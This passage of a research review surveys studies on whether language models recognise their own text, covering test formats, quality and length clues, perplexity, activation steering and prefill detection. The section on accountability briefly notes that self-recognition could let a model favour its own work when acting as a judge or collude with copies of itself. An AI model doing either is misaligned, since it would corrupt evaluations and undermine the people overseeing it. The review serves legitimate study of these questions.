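Bai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025, reporting that models consistently failed to recognize their own writing. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and one model each from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from twenty prompts for stories, technical explanations and opinion pieces. Every model then judged all 2,000 texts, one at a time.

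When asked whether they had written a text, the ten models answered correctly 82.1% of the time on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. Bai and colleagues count this as failure because a model that always answered "no" would score 90%. However, answers that score below 90% could still contain some information about authorship.

Average accuracy and F1 can't settle whether the ten models had a moderate ability to recognize their own texts. In this pool, a hypothetical evaluator that labels half of its own texts and 21% of the others as its own would have a raw accuracy of 76% and an F1 just under 30%. Both numbers are consistent with the published results, in which no model's F1 reached 30%. Yet the evaluator's balanced score S, which gives equal weight to its own texts and the others, would be about 0.65, well above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

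The evidence is stronger for some of the models. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text as their own, so their answers hardly distinguish their own writing from anyone else's. Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed most of the long texts and was right only 11.4% of the time. Even if it claimed every text it had written, it would have been right about fewer than 2% of the others, so its S is at most 0.51.

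Gemini also accounts for much of the drop in accuracy on longer texts. Bai and colleagues call this drop counterintuitive, since longer texts offer more clues. Average accuracy across the ten models fell by 9.8 points, and the published ranges imply that Gemini alone contributed between 3.7 and 7.9 of those points by switching to "yes". In a pool where "no" is nearly always right, a model that says "yes" more often loses accuracy even if it separates the texts as well as before.

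The second task, naming the author from a list of the ten models, does not have this problem, but accuracy was only between 10 and 11% for both lengths, and guessing gives 10%. The evaluators named a GPT or Claude model for 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones, although those families had written only 40%. Five of the ten models never named themselves on short texts, and six never did on long ones. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right only about its own texts.

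To check whether the evaluators lacked information about the possible authors, Bai and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no task with the ten candidates listed in the prompt. The results changed little. They also read the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea. An evaluator that follows such a rule could have a fair amount of information about authorship without ever revealing it in a yes-or-no answer. Bai and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition.

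### Does accountability need recognition?

Bai and colleagues regard the failure as a problem for trust. They argue that people rely on one another to be accountable, which means owning one's successes and mistakes. A model must recognise an output as its own before it can take responsibility for it, so they conclude that a model without self-recognition cannot be accountable. They add that personality questionnaires for language models become less convincing if the model has no stable picture of itself to report on. They also see risks in self-recognition, since a model that recognises its own work could favour that work when acting as a judge, or collude with copies of itself.

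The argument is weakest where it moves from ownership to recognition. A doctor who has forgotten writing a prescription is still responsible for it if she signed it. The signed record establishes that, and her memory or ability to recognise her own style adds little. A developer's logs can likewise show which model produced a text, more reliably than any judgment of style. Recognition would matter mainly where no log exists, and even there an evaluator that recognised 70% of its own texts would disown the other 30%. GPT-5 arguably gave the more responsible answer when it refused to claim a text it could not be sure was its own. The argument gives a reason to keep good records of authorship, but only a weak reason to want models that recognise their own prose.

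### Pairs, single texts and turns

St. Amand and colleagues tested the same models in several formats, so their results do more to explain the conflicting findings than another single-format test would. They used 21 models from seven developers and ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 24 evaluators. The texts that weren't a model's own all came from other models in the set.

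A few evaluators did very well at picking their own text from a pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 (without reasoning) scored about 80% or more on each of the four kinds of writing, and Qwen 3.0 80B scored about 95% on summaries of how-to articles. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below chance on several kinds, meaning they picked the other model's text more often than their own.

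On single texts, most evaluators' scores moved close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth, and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth. Claude Opus 4.1 kept a high score on everything except code, and GPT 4.1 did well on all four kinds of writing.

Raw accuracy depends on how strong the rivals are, because evaluators tend to pick the better text as their own. St. Amand and colleagues therefore also estimate how accurate each evaluator would be against a rival with the same rating on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The table gives these estimates for seven evaluators. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not take the assistant-turn tests.

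| Evaluator | Pair, user turn | Single text, user turn | Pair, assistant turns | Single text, assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% | 72% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% | 79% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 53% | 69% | 52% |
| GPT 4.1 | 53% | 60% | 52% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% | 51% | 51% |
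| Average of all evaluators in the format | 60% | 54% | 60% | 52% |

Llama 3.1 8B had poor raw accuracy in pairs, but it was the lowest-rated evaluator, so nearly all its rivals were stronger. Adjusted for this difference, its accuracy would be about 64% against an equally strong rival.

Placing texts in the user turn or in assistant turns affected accuracy less than showing one text or a pair. For the twelve evaluators with adjusted estimates in both layouts, average accuracy on pairs was 58% in the user turn and 60% in assistant turns. On single texts, it was 54% in the user turn and 52% in assistant turns. The median raw accuracy was higher in the user turn. Placement could still have a large effect on individual models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 54% to 69% when the pair moved into assistant turns. On single texts in an assistant turn, no evaluator's estimate was more than five points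 from chance.

The kind of writing also mattered, but no kind was easiest for every model. Evaluators most often scored best on the sensitive questions, especially if they reasoned first. But Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored below chance on them, as did Claude Haiku 3.5 when judging pairs. Results on code varied widely, and Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse on code when it reasoned first than when it answered at once. Summaries and open-ended chat produced some models' best scores and other models' worst. GPT-OSS 120B did far better on single answers to sensitive questions than on pairs, but it had refused most of those questions, so this result is weak evidence about its style.

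### How much the format can explain

Any evaluator finds it harder to recognize its own writing in single texts than in pairs. A simple noisy-score model gives a rough estimate of the difference. In this model, an evaluator scores its own text X higher on average than another text, and both scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 1. The accuracy in pairs is $\Phi(X/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With a single text, the evaluator does best by claiming the text when its score is more than halfway from the other text's average to its own, which gives an accuracy of $\Phi(X/2)$. For X = 1, the accuracy is 76% in pairs and 69% on single texts.

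Applied to the user-turn estimates in the table, the model predicts that Gemini 2.5 Pro should fall from 75% in pairs to 68% on single texts, but it fell to 51%. Qwen 3.0 80B should have fallen from 78% to 71% and also ended at 51%. Losing the second text therefore accounts for only about seven points of each drop. A badly placed threshold may explain the rest. An evaluator with X = 1 can score as low as 51% if it gives almost the same answer to everything, for example by claiming 3% of its own texts and 0.2% of the others. These models may also have judged pairs by a comparison, such as which text was better, that does not help with a single text. Claude Opus 4.1 came much closer to the prediction, scoring 62% against an expected 66%. Contrary to the prediction, GPT 4.1 did better on single texts than in pairs, and St. Amand and colleagues found no clear reason for its improvement on open-ended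 chat.

The model is crude, since it treats all rivals and kinds of writing alike. But it suggests that the change of format makes the task somewhat harder for every language model and also exposes each one's tendency to claim or disown texts, which can reduce accuracy far more.

St. Amand and colleagues conclude that such design choices account for much of the disagreement among earlier studies. The difference between testing with pairs and with single texts supports this conclusion. Laine and colleagues used only pairs, Panickssery and colleagues got their best results from pairs, and Bai and colleagues used only single texts. But turn placement can't have contributed, because all the earlier studies put the texts in user turns.

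The studies disagreed partly because they scored answers differently, which could lead to opposite conclusions even about the same model. GPT-4 in the summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues and GPT-5 in the experiments by Bai and colleagues both answered "no" to nearly everything. Panickssery and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind GPT-4's answers and found that these differed between its own texts and others, while Bai and colleagues looked only at GPT-5's answers and found no difference.

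GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Kimi K2 took single-text tests in both of the larger studies, so their results can be compared more directly. The results agree for GPT-4.1 mini and Kimi K2 (without reasoning), whose adjusted accuracy was 52% and 50% in the study by St. Amand and colleagues. GPT-4.1 reached 60% in that study but showed no sign of self-recognition in the other, where it had to name the author from a list of ten. Both studies showed it one text at a time, so the number of texts can't explain the difference. The difference could come from the list of names, the kind of writing, or the prompt, since St. Amand and colleagues showed the model the original request and told it that half the texts were its own.

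The comparison text may matter as much as the format, but this remains untested. Panickssery and colleagues found that human summaries were the easiest for GPT-4 to rule out, even when it saw one text at a time. Both studies that report self-recognition included human writing. Bai and colleagues, who report failure, and St. Amand and colleagues did not include any, so their experiments cannot show how much of the earlier success came from the easier task of telling machine text from human text.

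The studies also tested different models, and none appears in both the 2024 summary experiments and the study by Bai and colleagues. Within the 21-model study, evaluators using the same format range from 44 to 78% against an equally rated rival, a wider spread than the gap between the average scores for pairs and single texts. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers a possible reason why model size would matter. The study measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, as models processed different texts. Each of five chat models had lower entropy on its own text than on text from any of the others. This difference was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew steadily up to about 70 billion. Small models may therefore lack this signal whatever the test format. Lower entropy does not show that a model uses the signal when asked who wrote a text.

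The test format thus explains why the same model can score well in one study and poorly in another. It does not explain why only some models can recognize their own writing when shown a single text, or how much the early results depended on using human-written texts for comparison.

### Newer models

All the results so far come from models released before 2026. The most recent models St. Amand and colleagues tested, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 and are several releases behind the latest models. *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), a study of how models describe their own behaviour, said it was still contested whether a model recognises its own text. Three other studies from the autumn of 2026 include newer models, but none asks a model to pick out text it actually wrote.

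*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a person or a machine had written a text. Fifteen models, among them Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote 1,000 texts and then judged all 15,000, along with 1,000 human ones. Average accuracy rose from 52% for the two oldest models to 94% for the eight from 2026. A model that recognised its own texts would know that a machine had written them, so it should judge them more accurately than other models' texts. The 2026 models showed no such advantage on average, with 91.3% accuracy on their own texts and 91.5% on those of their contemporaries.

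Some models scored higher on their own texts than on those of other 2026 models, and others scored lower. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.9 points higher and MiMo V2.5 Pro 5.9, while GLM-5.1 scored 5.8 points lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.1. Half of each test consisted of the same human texts, so Gemini's lower score means that it mistook its own writing for human about ten percentage points more often than it did the other models' writing. This is good evidence that Gemini did not recognise its own texts in this task, or at least did not use that knowledge. The test is less informative for models that were right nearly every time, because recognition could hardly have improved their scores.

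Li and colleagues asked 25 open-weight models who had written a message, and seven distinguished messages in the assistant role from the same messages in other roles. The role label determined the right answer, so the result does not show whether these models know their own style.

The strongest sign of change comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models by 11 developers, then showed a model a single text and asked it to name the developer and the model without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight developers, the two models were right at most 35% of the time.

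This is far better than the near-chance results of 2025, when evaluators credited almost everything to GPT or Claude and were usually wrong. The question is easier, because any model from the right developer counts as correct. But in a small trial, Bai and colleagues saw no improvement when they asked for families instead of exact models, so the easier question probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The prompt may also have helped, since it asked for a list of observations with quotations before the verdict. Newer models are also much better at related tasks. When Desai and colleagues asked whether a person or a machine had written a text, and which had come up with its ideas, GPT-4o got both answers right for 27% of documents, GPT-5.2 for 59% and Claude Fable 5.2 for 91%.

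For self-recognition, the 98% needs two qualifications. First, it measures how often the evaluator names the right developer for texts from these three companies, not how often it is right when it names one of them. The evaluators usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, and Qwen3.8 texts for GPT's. Desai and colleagues suggest a possible cause is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. A Claude model with this skill would therefore identify Claude's writing reliably but also mistake much of Kimi's writing for its own family's. Second, naming Anthropic as the source of a text is different from answering "yes" to "Did you write this?", as GPT-5's reluctance to claim any text shows.

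## Which clues models use to claim a text

An evaluator that picks its own text from a pair may have recognised its style. It may instead have picked the text that was better, longer or easier for it to predict, which happened to be its own. These explanations imply different mistakes, so researchers can partly separate them by changing the competing text, the length of the texts or the evaluator's activations.

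### Claiming the better text

Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition in any of the ten models in their security-question test, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Several models chose their own answer more than half of the time. Others chose it much less than half of the time, which is harder to explain. A model with no information about authorship should score 50%, so something drew these models towards the other answer.

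The results for particular pairs of models suggest that the clue was answer quality. When Claude 3 Opus was paired with GPT-3.5, both models mostly picked the Opus answer. Opus chose its own in about 88% of cases, while GPT-3.5 chose its own in only about 30%. The ten models favoured each model's answers in roughly the same order, and apart from GPT-4 this order resembled the ranking on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The pattern held when the researchers limited answer length, and it changed little when they asked which answer a model preferred instead of which one it had written. It became much weaker when the two answers were unrelated, which makes their quality harder to compare.

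St. Amand and colleagues call this strategy the quality heuristic, meaning that the evaluator claims the text that looks better, whoever wrote it. The heuristic may not fully explain the results, even for Opus and GPT-3.5. If both models ranked answers in the same way and equally firmly, their rates of choosing their own answers would add up to 100%, but they add up to 118%. The extra 18 percentage points could come from some real recognition, or GPT-3.5 could be a less consistent judge of quality and so have picked the weaker answer, its own, more often by accident.

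Davidson and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from post-training. Developers commonly have a model produce several answers and reward the ones that people, or another model, rate highest. A model may learn to identify such answers better than it learns to write them. When asked which answer is its own, it may choose the one closest to what its training rewarded. Large pools of human raters probably have similar tastes, which would explain why models from different companies agree. This is a conjecture, since the study did not vary how models were trained.

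### Accuracy against an equally rated rival

To estimate how much of recognition is really a judgment of quality, St. Amand and colleagues compared accuracy with the gap in Arena rating between the evaluator and the rival. Arena ratings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess and on which only differences matter. A model with a lead of $d$ points should win a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

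of the votes, or 64% for a lead of 100 points.

The researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy as a function of $d$, the evaluator's rating minus the rival's. Each combination of evaluator and kind of writing has its own starting level, but all share one slope. The slope therefore reflects how the same evaluator does against weaker and stronger rivals on the same kind of writing, and differences in skill between evaluators do not affect it. For pairs in the user turn, the average line is

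$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.60 + 0.15 \times \frac{d}{100}.$$

An average evaluator should thus score about 75% against a rival 100 points weaker, 60% against an equal and 45% against a rival 100 points stronger. Its expected score drops to chance (50%) when the rival is 67 points stronger, so an evaluator can do worse than chance against strong rivals even though it does better than chance against its equals.

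The slope is also close to what human votes would produce. If an evaluator judged quality as Arena's voters do and claimed the text it preferred, a lead of 100 rating points would raise its accuracy by about 14 points. The fitted slope gives 15. This may be a coincidence, because the texts in the study differ from those on Arena, and the slope for pairs in assistant turns is only 0.09. For single texts, the slope is 0.06 in the user turn and 0.05 in the assistant turn, partly because the correction for uniform answers halves the effect of the rival.

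Depending on the format, the rating gap explains 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$) within each evaluator and kind of writing. The rest may partly reflect recognition, but it also reflects chance, differences in how similarly two models write, and quality differences that the ratings miss.

The fitted value at $d = 0$, where the evaluator and its rival are equally rated, gives better evidence of recognition. An evaluator that uses only the quality heuristic should score 50% there, because it should pick the rival's text as often as its own. For pairs in the user turn, 21 of the 23 evaluators with a rating have a fitted value above 50%, and for 17 of them the whole 95% interval is above 50%. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite has an interval entirely below 50%. For pairs in assistant turns, all twelve evaluators are above 50%, nine of them clearly. The intervals are somewhat too narrow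 because the calculation ignores that all evaluators face the same rivals.

Some of these values are extrapolations. Llama 3.1 8B has a rating of 1211, about 170 points below its average rival and 82 points below even its weakest rated rival. The line puts its expected raw accuracy near 0.64 − 0.15 × 1.7, or 39%. The model never faced an equally rated rival, so its 64% against an equal is a prediction from the line and is only as reliable as the shared slope.

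Elo also measures how human voters rate a model on average across Arena's prompts, not the quality of each text. Two models with equal ratings may differ at summarising how-to articles, and the better summariser would then score above 50% through quality alone. But for every model that is better at a task than its rating suggests, another should be worse, so such errors do not easily explain why nearly all the evaluators scored above 50%.

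A more serious problem is that evaluators may have their own tastes. The training that shaped a model's writing probably also shaped its standard of good writing. Each evaluator would then rate its own texts higher than human voters do, and every value at equal rating could lie above 50% even if no evaluator knew who had written what. The answers to the preference questions fit this explanation. In pairs, how often an evaluator claimed its own text closely followed how often it called that text better, with an $R^2$ between 0.61 and 0.89 for the four kinds of writing. The link was weaker for single texts, at 0.04 to 0.75, although those scores were so close to chance that there was less variation to explain. Evaluators that recognised their own text and rated it higher for that reason would also produce the close link in pairs, so the correlation doesn't show whether preference leads to the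 claims or recognition leads to the preference.

St. Amand and colleagues also analyzed separately the pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other. Across all pairs, stronger evaluators were much more accurate, with correlations between rating and accuracy of 0.58 to 0.80. Among closely matched models, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.27, as the quality heuristic would predict. Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro still did well. However, this restriction leaves few comparisons, and many are between models from the same developer, whose shared training could raise or lower the scores.

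### Length and stock phrases

A model may also claim a text because of its length. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested the chat version of Llama 3 8B on four datasets: two of news summaries, one of answers based on Wikipedia articles, and one of continuations of documents and online posts. At first, the model could tell its own texts from human ones on all four datasets, and from those of other models on three. But its news summaries were about 1.5 times as long as the human ones, and it used this difference to tell them apart.

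When the researchers then trimmed all texts to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models. It could still distinguish its texts from human ones, though usually less accurately than before. On the Wikipedia answers, its accuracy against humans rose, because the human answers had been longer and the difference in length had misled it.

Length may still be a legitimate clue. The base model, the version before post-training, also responded to differences in length, but it wrongly attributed the longer news summaries to someone else. The chat model used length in the right direction, which Ackerman and Panickssery see as a sign that it had learned something true about its own output.

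Opening phrases also help some models pick out their own answers. Llama 3 70B tends to compliment the user or express excitement about the question, and Claude 3 Opus often declines a request as an AI system and then answers it anyway. Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4 label such openings and refusals in answers of at most 100 words. Opus picked its own answer 62% of the time when the answer contained neither, 82% when it had an opening remark and 75% when it had a refusal. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 67%, 80% and 88%. GPT-3.5 and Command R+ showed no measurable gain. The 62% and 67% on plain answers show that these phrases are not the only clue, but both models are among the stronger ones in the test and could have reached these scores by picking the better answer.

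Longer texts should offer more clues of every kind. When Ackerman and Panickssery showed Llama 3 8B a single text without the source article or instructions, the model scored near chance on most short texts and below chance, at 41%, on one-sentence summaries. It scored 66% on continuations and 62% on answers to Quora questions, both around 400 tokens long. The longer texts were also less formulaic, so length may not be the only reason. Bai and colleagues found the opposite trend, largely because one model claimed too many texts as its own.

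### Predictability

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. If the text consists of $N$ tokens and the model gives token $x_i$ the probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because most of its tokens are ones to which the model gave a high probability. An evaluator could therefore claim whichever of two texts has the lower perplexity, without any information about its style.

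Llama 3 8B does not seem to claim texts because they have low perplexity. Ackerman and Panickssery compared the perplexity of its texts with that of human texts on the same task. Its own text had the lower perplexity in 80% of pairs on one set of news summaries, 54% on the other, 64% on the Wikipedia answers and 99% on the continuations. Yet the link between relative perplexity and the model's confidence in its authorship was weak for every rival and dataset. No correlation exceeded 0.16, and most had the opposite sign to the one expected if the model claimed less surprising text. On the continuations, always claiming the text with the lower perplexity would have been almost perfectly accurate, but the model usually did worse. Low perplexity may still help to explain why models acting as judges favour their own outputs.

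Larger models also don't claim a text just because it is predictable. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama 3.1 70B about thirty one-sentence summaries from each of several sources. The model put the probability that it had written its own summaries at 0.85 to 0.88, unless the temperature had been high enough to garble them. The probability was near zero for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though the model has memorised them and can predict them very well. It was about as confident that it had written its base version's summaries as that it had written its own. It may have been judging whether it could have written a text rather than whether it did.

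A comparison of predictability does better than predictability alone, at least for this model. G. had it write summaries under 22 personas, set by a system prompt such as "You are a pirate", and then asked the model in its normal Assistant character whether it had written them. It claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. For each persona $p$, he measured the model's average entropy while it read the summaries as the Assistant and while it read them as the persona that had written them:

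$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p).$$

The Assistant claimed the summaries less often when this gap was larger (correlation −0.81). But the gap cannot explain why the model disclaims the Declaration of Independence, which should be easy to predict under any persona. The model probably disclaims that text because it can identify its source.

When the evaluator was a distinctive persona, such as the pirate or the dragon, the gap between evaluator and author no longer predicted its claims. Its claims correlated more with how much easier the text was to predict for the evaluator than for the Assistant. G. also tried 22 other personas as the baseline, but the Assistant was still among the three best for seven of the eight most distinctive evaluators. He speculates that the model does something like a likelihood-ratio test, comparing how probable the text is if the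 current persona wrote it with how probable it is if the Assistant did. The evidence consists of correlations in one model, and he found no similar baseline when the Assistant was the evaluator.

The same weights wrote all the persona summaries, so the Assistant was wrong, under the weights definition, each time it denied writing one. Llama 3.1 70B answered as if "you" meant the character it was playing.

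### Familiarity gained in training

A model that recognizes its own style probably learned to do so in post-training. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this by comparing the chat and base versions of Llama 3 8B on single texts. They counted how often a model gave "yes" a higher probability after one of its own texts than after a human one, a measure that works even for models that always give the same answer. The chat version succeeded 57% and 61% of the time on the two sets of news summaries, 66% on the continuations and 52% on the Wikipedia answers, where the result did not differ significantly from chance. The base version scored between 48% and 50% on all four. It was trained on huge amounts of human writing, so familiarity with human text alone would have helped it as much as the chat version.

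The researchers conclude that the chat version drew on experience with its own outputs from post-training. One objection is that a base model has not learned to answer questions, so it may fail because of the format. The base model's use of length in the paired test partly answers this objection, since it shows that the model responded to a real difference between the texts.

*From Simulation to Enaction* complicates this conclusion. It followed OLMo-3 32B, whose developer published checkpoints from every stage of training, and measured the model's entropy while it read its own text and other models' text. In the base model, entropy hardly differed between the two. A difference first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example dialogues, and only for text in an assistant turn. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, extended the difference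 to user turns and plain text, and reinforcement learning then widened it. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training use texts prepared in advance instead of the model's current output, so at least this implicit form of recognition can arise without training on what the model itself has just written.

A model may be able to claim its own texts just because it has learned how an assistant writes. Its output would seem familiar because it resembles the examples the model trained on. Output from other assistants with similar training should then seem familiar too. This would fit the results for Llama 3 8B, which could tell its trimmed texts from human ones but hardly from those of other chat models.

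According to G., Llama 3.1 70B can also identify famous human writers from a few snippets, and it seems to do so at some of the same layers and text positions as when it recognises its own writing. A model might therefore recognise its own style in much the same way as it recognises a well-known novelist's.

### A direction that controls claims of authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery also looked for a representation of authorship inside Llama 3 8B. As a model processes a token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. A direction in the residual stream is a particular pattern across these numbers, which researchers can add, subtract or remove while the model runs.

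The researchers started with 734 pairs of model and human texts that the model had judged correctly and confidently, and asked it about each text again with the answers labelled A and B. For the 290 pairs where it was right about both texts, they subtracted the average activations for the human texts from those for the model's own texts. They then removed the parts of this difference that also appeared when the model only had to output "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", or words such as "I" and "he". They took the remainder as their candidate for a self-recognition direction.

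Adding this direction around layers 14 to 16 with a suitable strength made the model claim every text, and subtracting it made the model disown every text. In open-ended conversation, adding the direction made the model say it had written a news report that it otherwise attributed to a journalist. Adding it at layer 16 had no effect on an unrelated task with yes-or-no answers, so the direction does not just make the model agree. Subtracting it strongly had a modest effect on that task, perhaps because "not me" overlaps with other kinds of denial.

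Steering can produce behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, so the researchers also removed the direction at the point where the model answers. The model then claimed authorship of under 30% of texts, down from about 50%. Removal had no effect on unrelated tasks or on the base model. This is good evidence that the chat version uses the direction when it claims a text. In another experiment, the researchers added the direction to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the answer. This made the model more likely to claim that text, and adding the direction to one text of a pair could change which one the model chose.

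The direction seems to matter less for noticing the clues. Removing it from the tokens of the texts made the model less confident in the right answer in only 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The model must detect most features of its style in some other way.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents "my text" or "text that sounds like an assistant". The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or highly technical. Post-training rewards the first kind and discourages much of the second. Both readings remain possible because the comparison texts were all written by humans. To decide between them, researchers would have to build the direction from pairs in which another chat model wrote the comparison text.

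G. found a second way to control such claims in Llama 3.1 70B, using a direction related to entropy. Without steering, the model assigned a probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. Steering strongly towards low entropy raised both probabilities to about 0.99, and steering strongly towards high entropy lowered both to about 0.05. At either extreme, the model gives nearly the same answer for every text, so it no longer distinguishes between authors. Both this direction and the one in Llama 3 8B can therefore set how readily a model claims text, which is different from distinguishing its own text from that of others.

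The effect also depended on where he applied the push. When he changed only the tokens before the summary, the probability that the model claimed a human summary rose from 0.16 to 0.71. When he changed only the summary's own tokens, a strong push in either direction made the model deny writing its own text and never made it claim human text. No single direction he measured correlated with the model's claims much above 0.6. He concludes that the model's answer depends on several partly redundant signals.

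### When the answer leaves out what the model represents

A model's activations can distinguish its own texts from others even when its answers do not. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found this in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. When asked about single texts, the models were right 39%, 49% and 49% of the time on average. In plots of their activations, however, their own texts formed groups largely separate from texts by people and ChatGPT. The paper calls this unexpressed ability to distinguish texts "implicit territorial awareness".

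To bring it out, the researchers collected labelled texts, recorded the model's final internal state after each one, and computed for each source the 64 directions that best capture its texts. They assigned each new text to the source whose directions more strongly matched the model's internal state, then pushed that state towards the word for that answer. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

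These figures measure how well a classifier works, because the method uses labelled examples to decide who wrote the text and then makes the model output that answer. They show that the activations contain information about authorship, but not that the models recognise themselves, since the activations also separate ChatGPT's texts from human ones, neither of which the model wrote. For Qwen, the classifier was right 99.5% of the time against human texts and 94% against ChatGPT's, but only 74% against DeepSeek's and 66% against Llama's, so much of the information may concern broad kinds of writing.

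Zhou and colleagues blame the information lost in the final step of the computation, when a model reduces thousands of numbers to a choice of one word. But this loss occurs every time a model answers a question, even correctly, and a yes-or-no answer requires preserving only one distinction. The loss alone therefore does not explain why the model preserves the wrong one.

*Represented but misread* (2026) offers a more specific explanation for a related task, telling AI text from human text. It compared two directions in a model's activations: one that separates the two kinds of text, and one that the model's answers follow. In some set-ups these directions were largely opposite, and the answers were clearly less accurate than chance. The model had the information but used it in reverse, as the base version of Llama 3 8B did with length. In 23 of 25 set-ups, moving the model's internal state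 for a text from the human average to the AI average shifted the answer in the same direction as real AI text did, which suggests that the answers depend on this information. These experiments did not show what post-training changes about authorship.

Researchers who can read a model's activations don't have to rely on its answer. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) proposes detecting AI text by passing a text back through the model suspected of writing it and examining the activations. It reports that this method reliably distinguishes even very short AI texts from human ones. The method can also steer the model while it writes, which leaves a signature that the same model's activations later reveal. In that case, the detector looks for a mark that its operators added, and it works whether or not the model would claim the text if asked.

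## Detecting words put into the model's own turn

Any instance of a model can use style, length and predictability as clues to whether the model wrote a text. An instance asked about a turn in its own conversation may have another clue, because it has processed everything before that turn. Before a chat model writes the first word of a reply, its activations already carry information about the reply's content. If the reply in the conversation is about something else, the model could detect the mismatch. An instance that sees only the reply, in a fresh context, cannot make this comparison, even though it has the same weights.

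Researchers test this with prefills, which are words that someone else inserts into the assistant turn. A prefill can be the opening of a reply, which the model then continues, or a whole earlier turn.

An instance has no record of which words it wrote, because the activations that follow a word are the same whether the model generated it or a person inserted it. The model can only check whether the word fits what it was about to write. If the inserted word is the one it would have chosen anyway, the model can't detect the insertion. A second instance with the same weights could also reproduce the same activations by reading the whole conversation. The evidence is therefore more about whether a model with these weights would have written the word in this context than about whether this instance wrote it.

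### Planting an intention

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, tests whether a model consults its earlier activations when it denies having meant to say a word. The model reads a sentence and has to say which word comes to mind. Lindsey forces the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually answer correctly that it was an accident, but they could do this by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" is unrelated to it, as any other reader could.

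Lindsey therefore repeats the conversation with the same text, but adds a pattern that stands for "bread" to the model's activations while it reads the sentence. To get this pattern, he records the activations just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. Claude Opus 4.1 now often says that it meant to say "bread" and makes up a reason why the word came to mind.

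Lindsey ran this on 50 pairs, each a sentence and a forced word, and counted how often the model called the word an accident. As a control, he planted a different word, and he reported the drop relative to whichever control had fewer such answers. Planting "bread" after the forced reply, while the model read the follow-up question, did not produce a similar drop. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the planted concept had not overwritten the text.

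The experiment covered nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and versions of them trained to avoid refusals. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The paper's success rate of about 20% for these two models comes from a separate task, in which Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to first report the injection and only then name the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models reported one.

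Lindsey notes that he used only one or a few prompts per experiment, that the planted patterns may carry other meanings, and that models never encounter such injections in training or normal use. He suspects that the mechanism is narrow and stresses that these abilities are unreliable. The forced-word test has two further limits. The model did not choose the word in any condition, so the results do not show how often it would disown a word it had chosen. The planted pattern may also change how the model interprets the sentence, so that "bread" seems a natural association in retrospect, and the copying check does not rule this out.

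### Swapping the stored question

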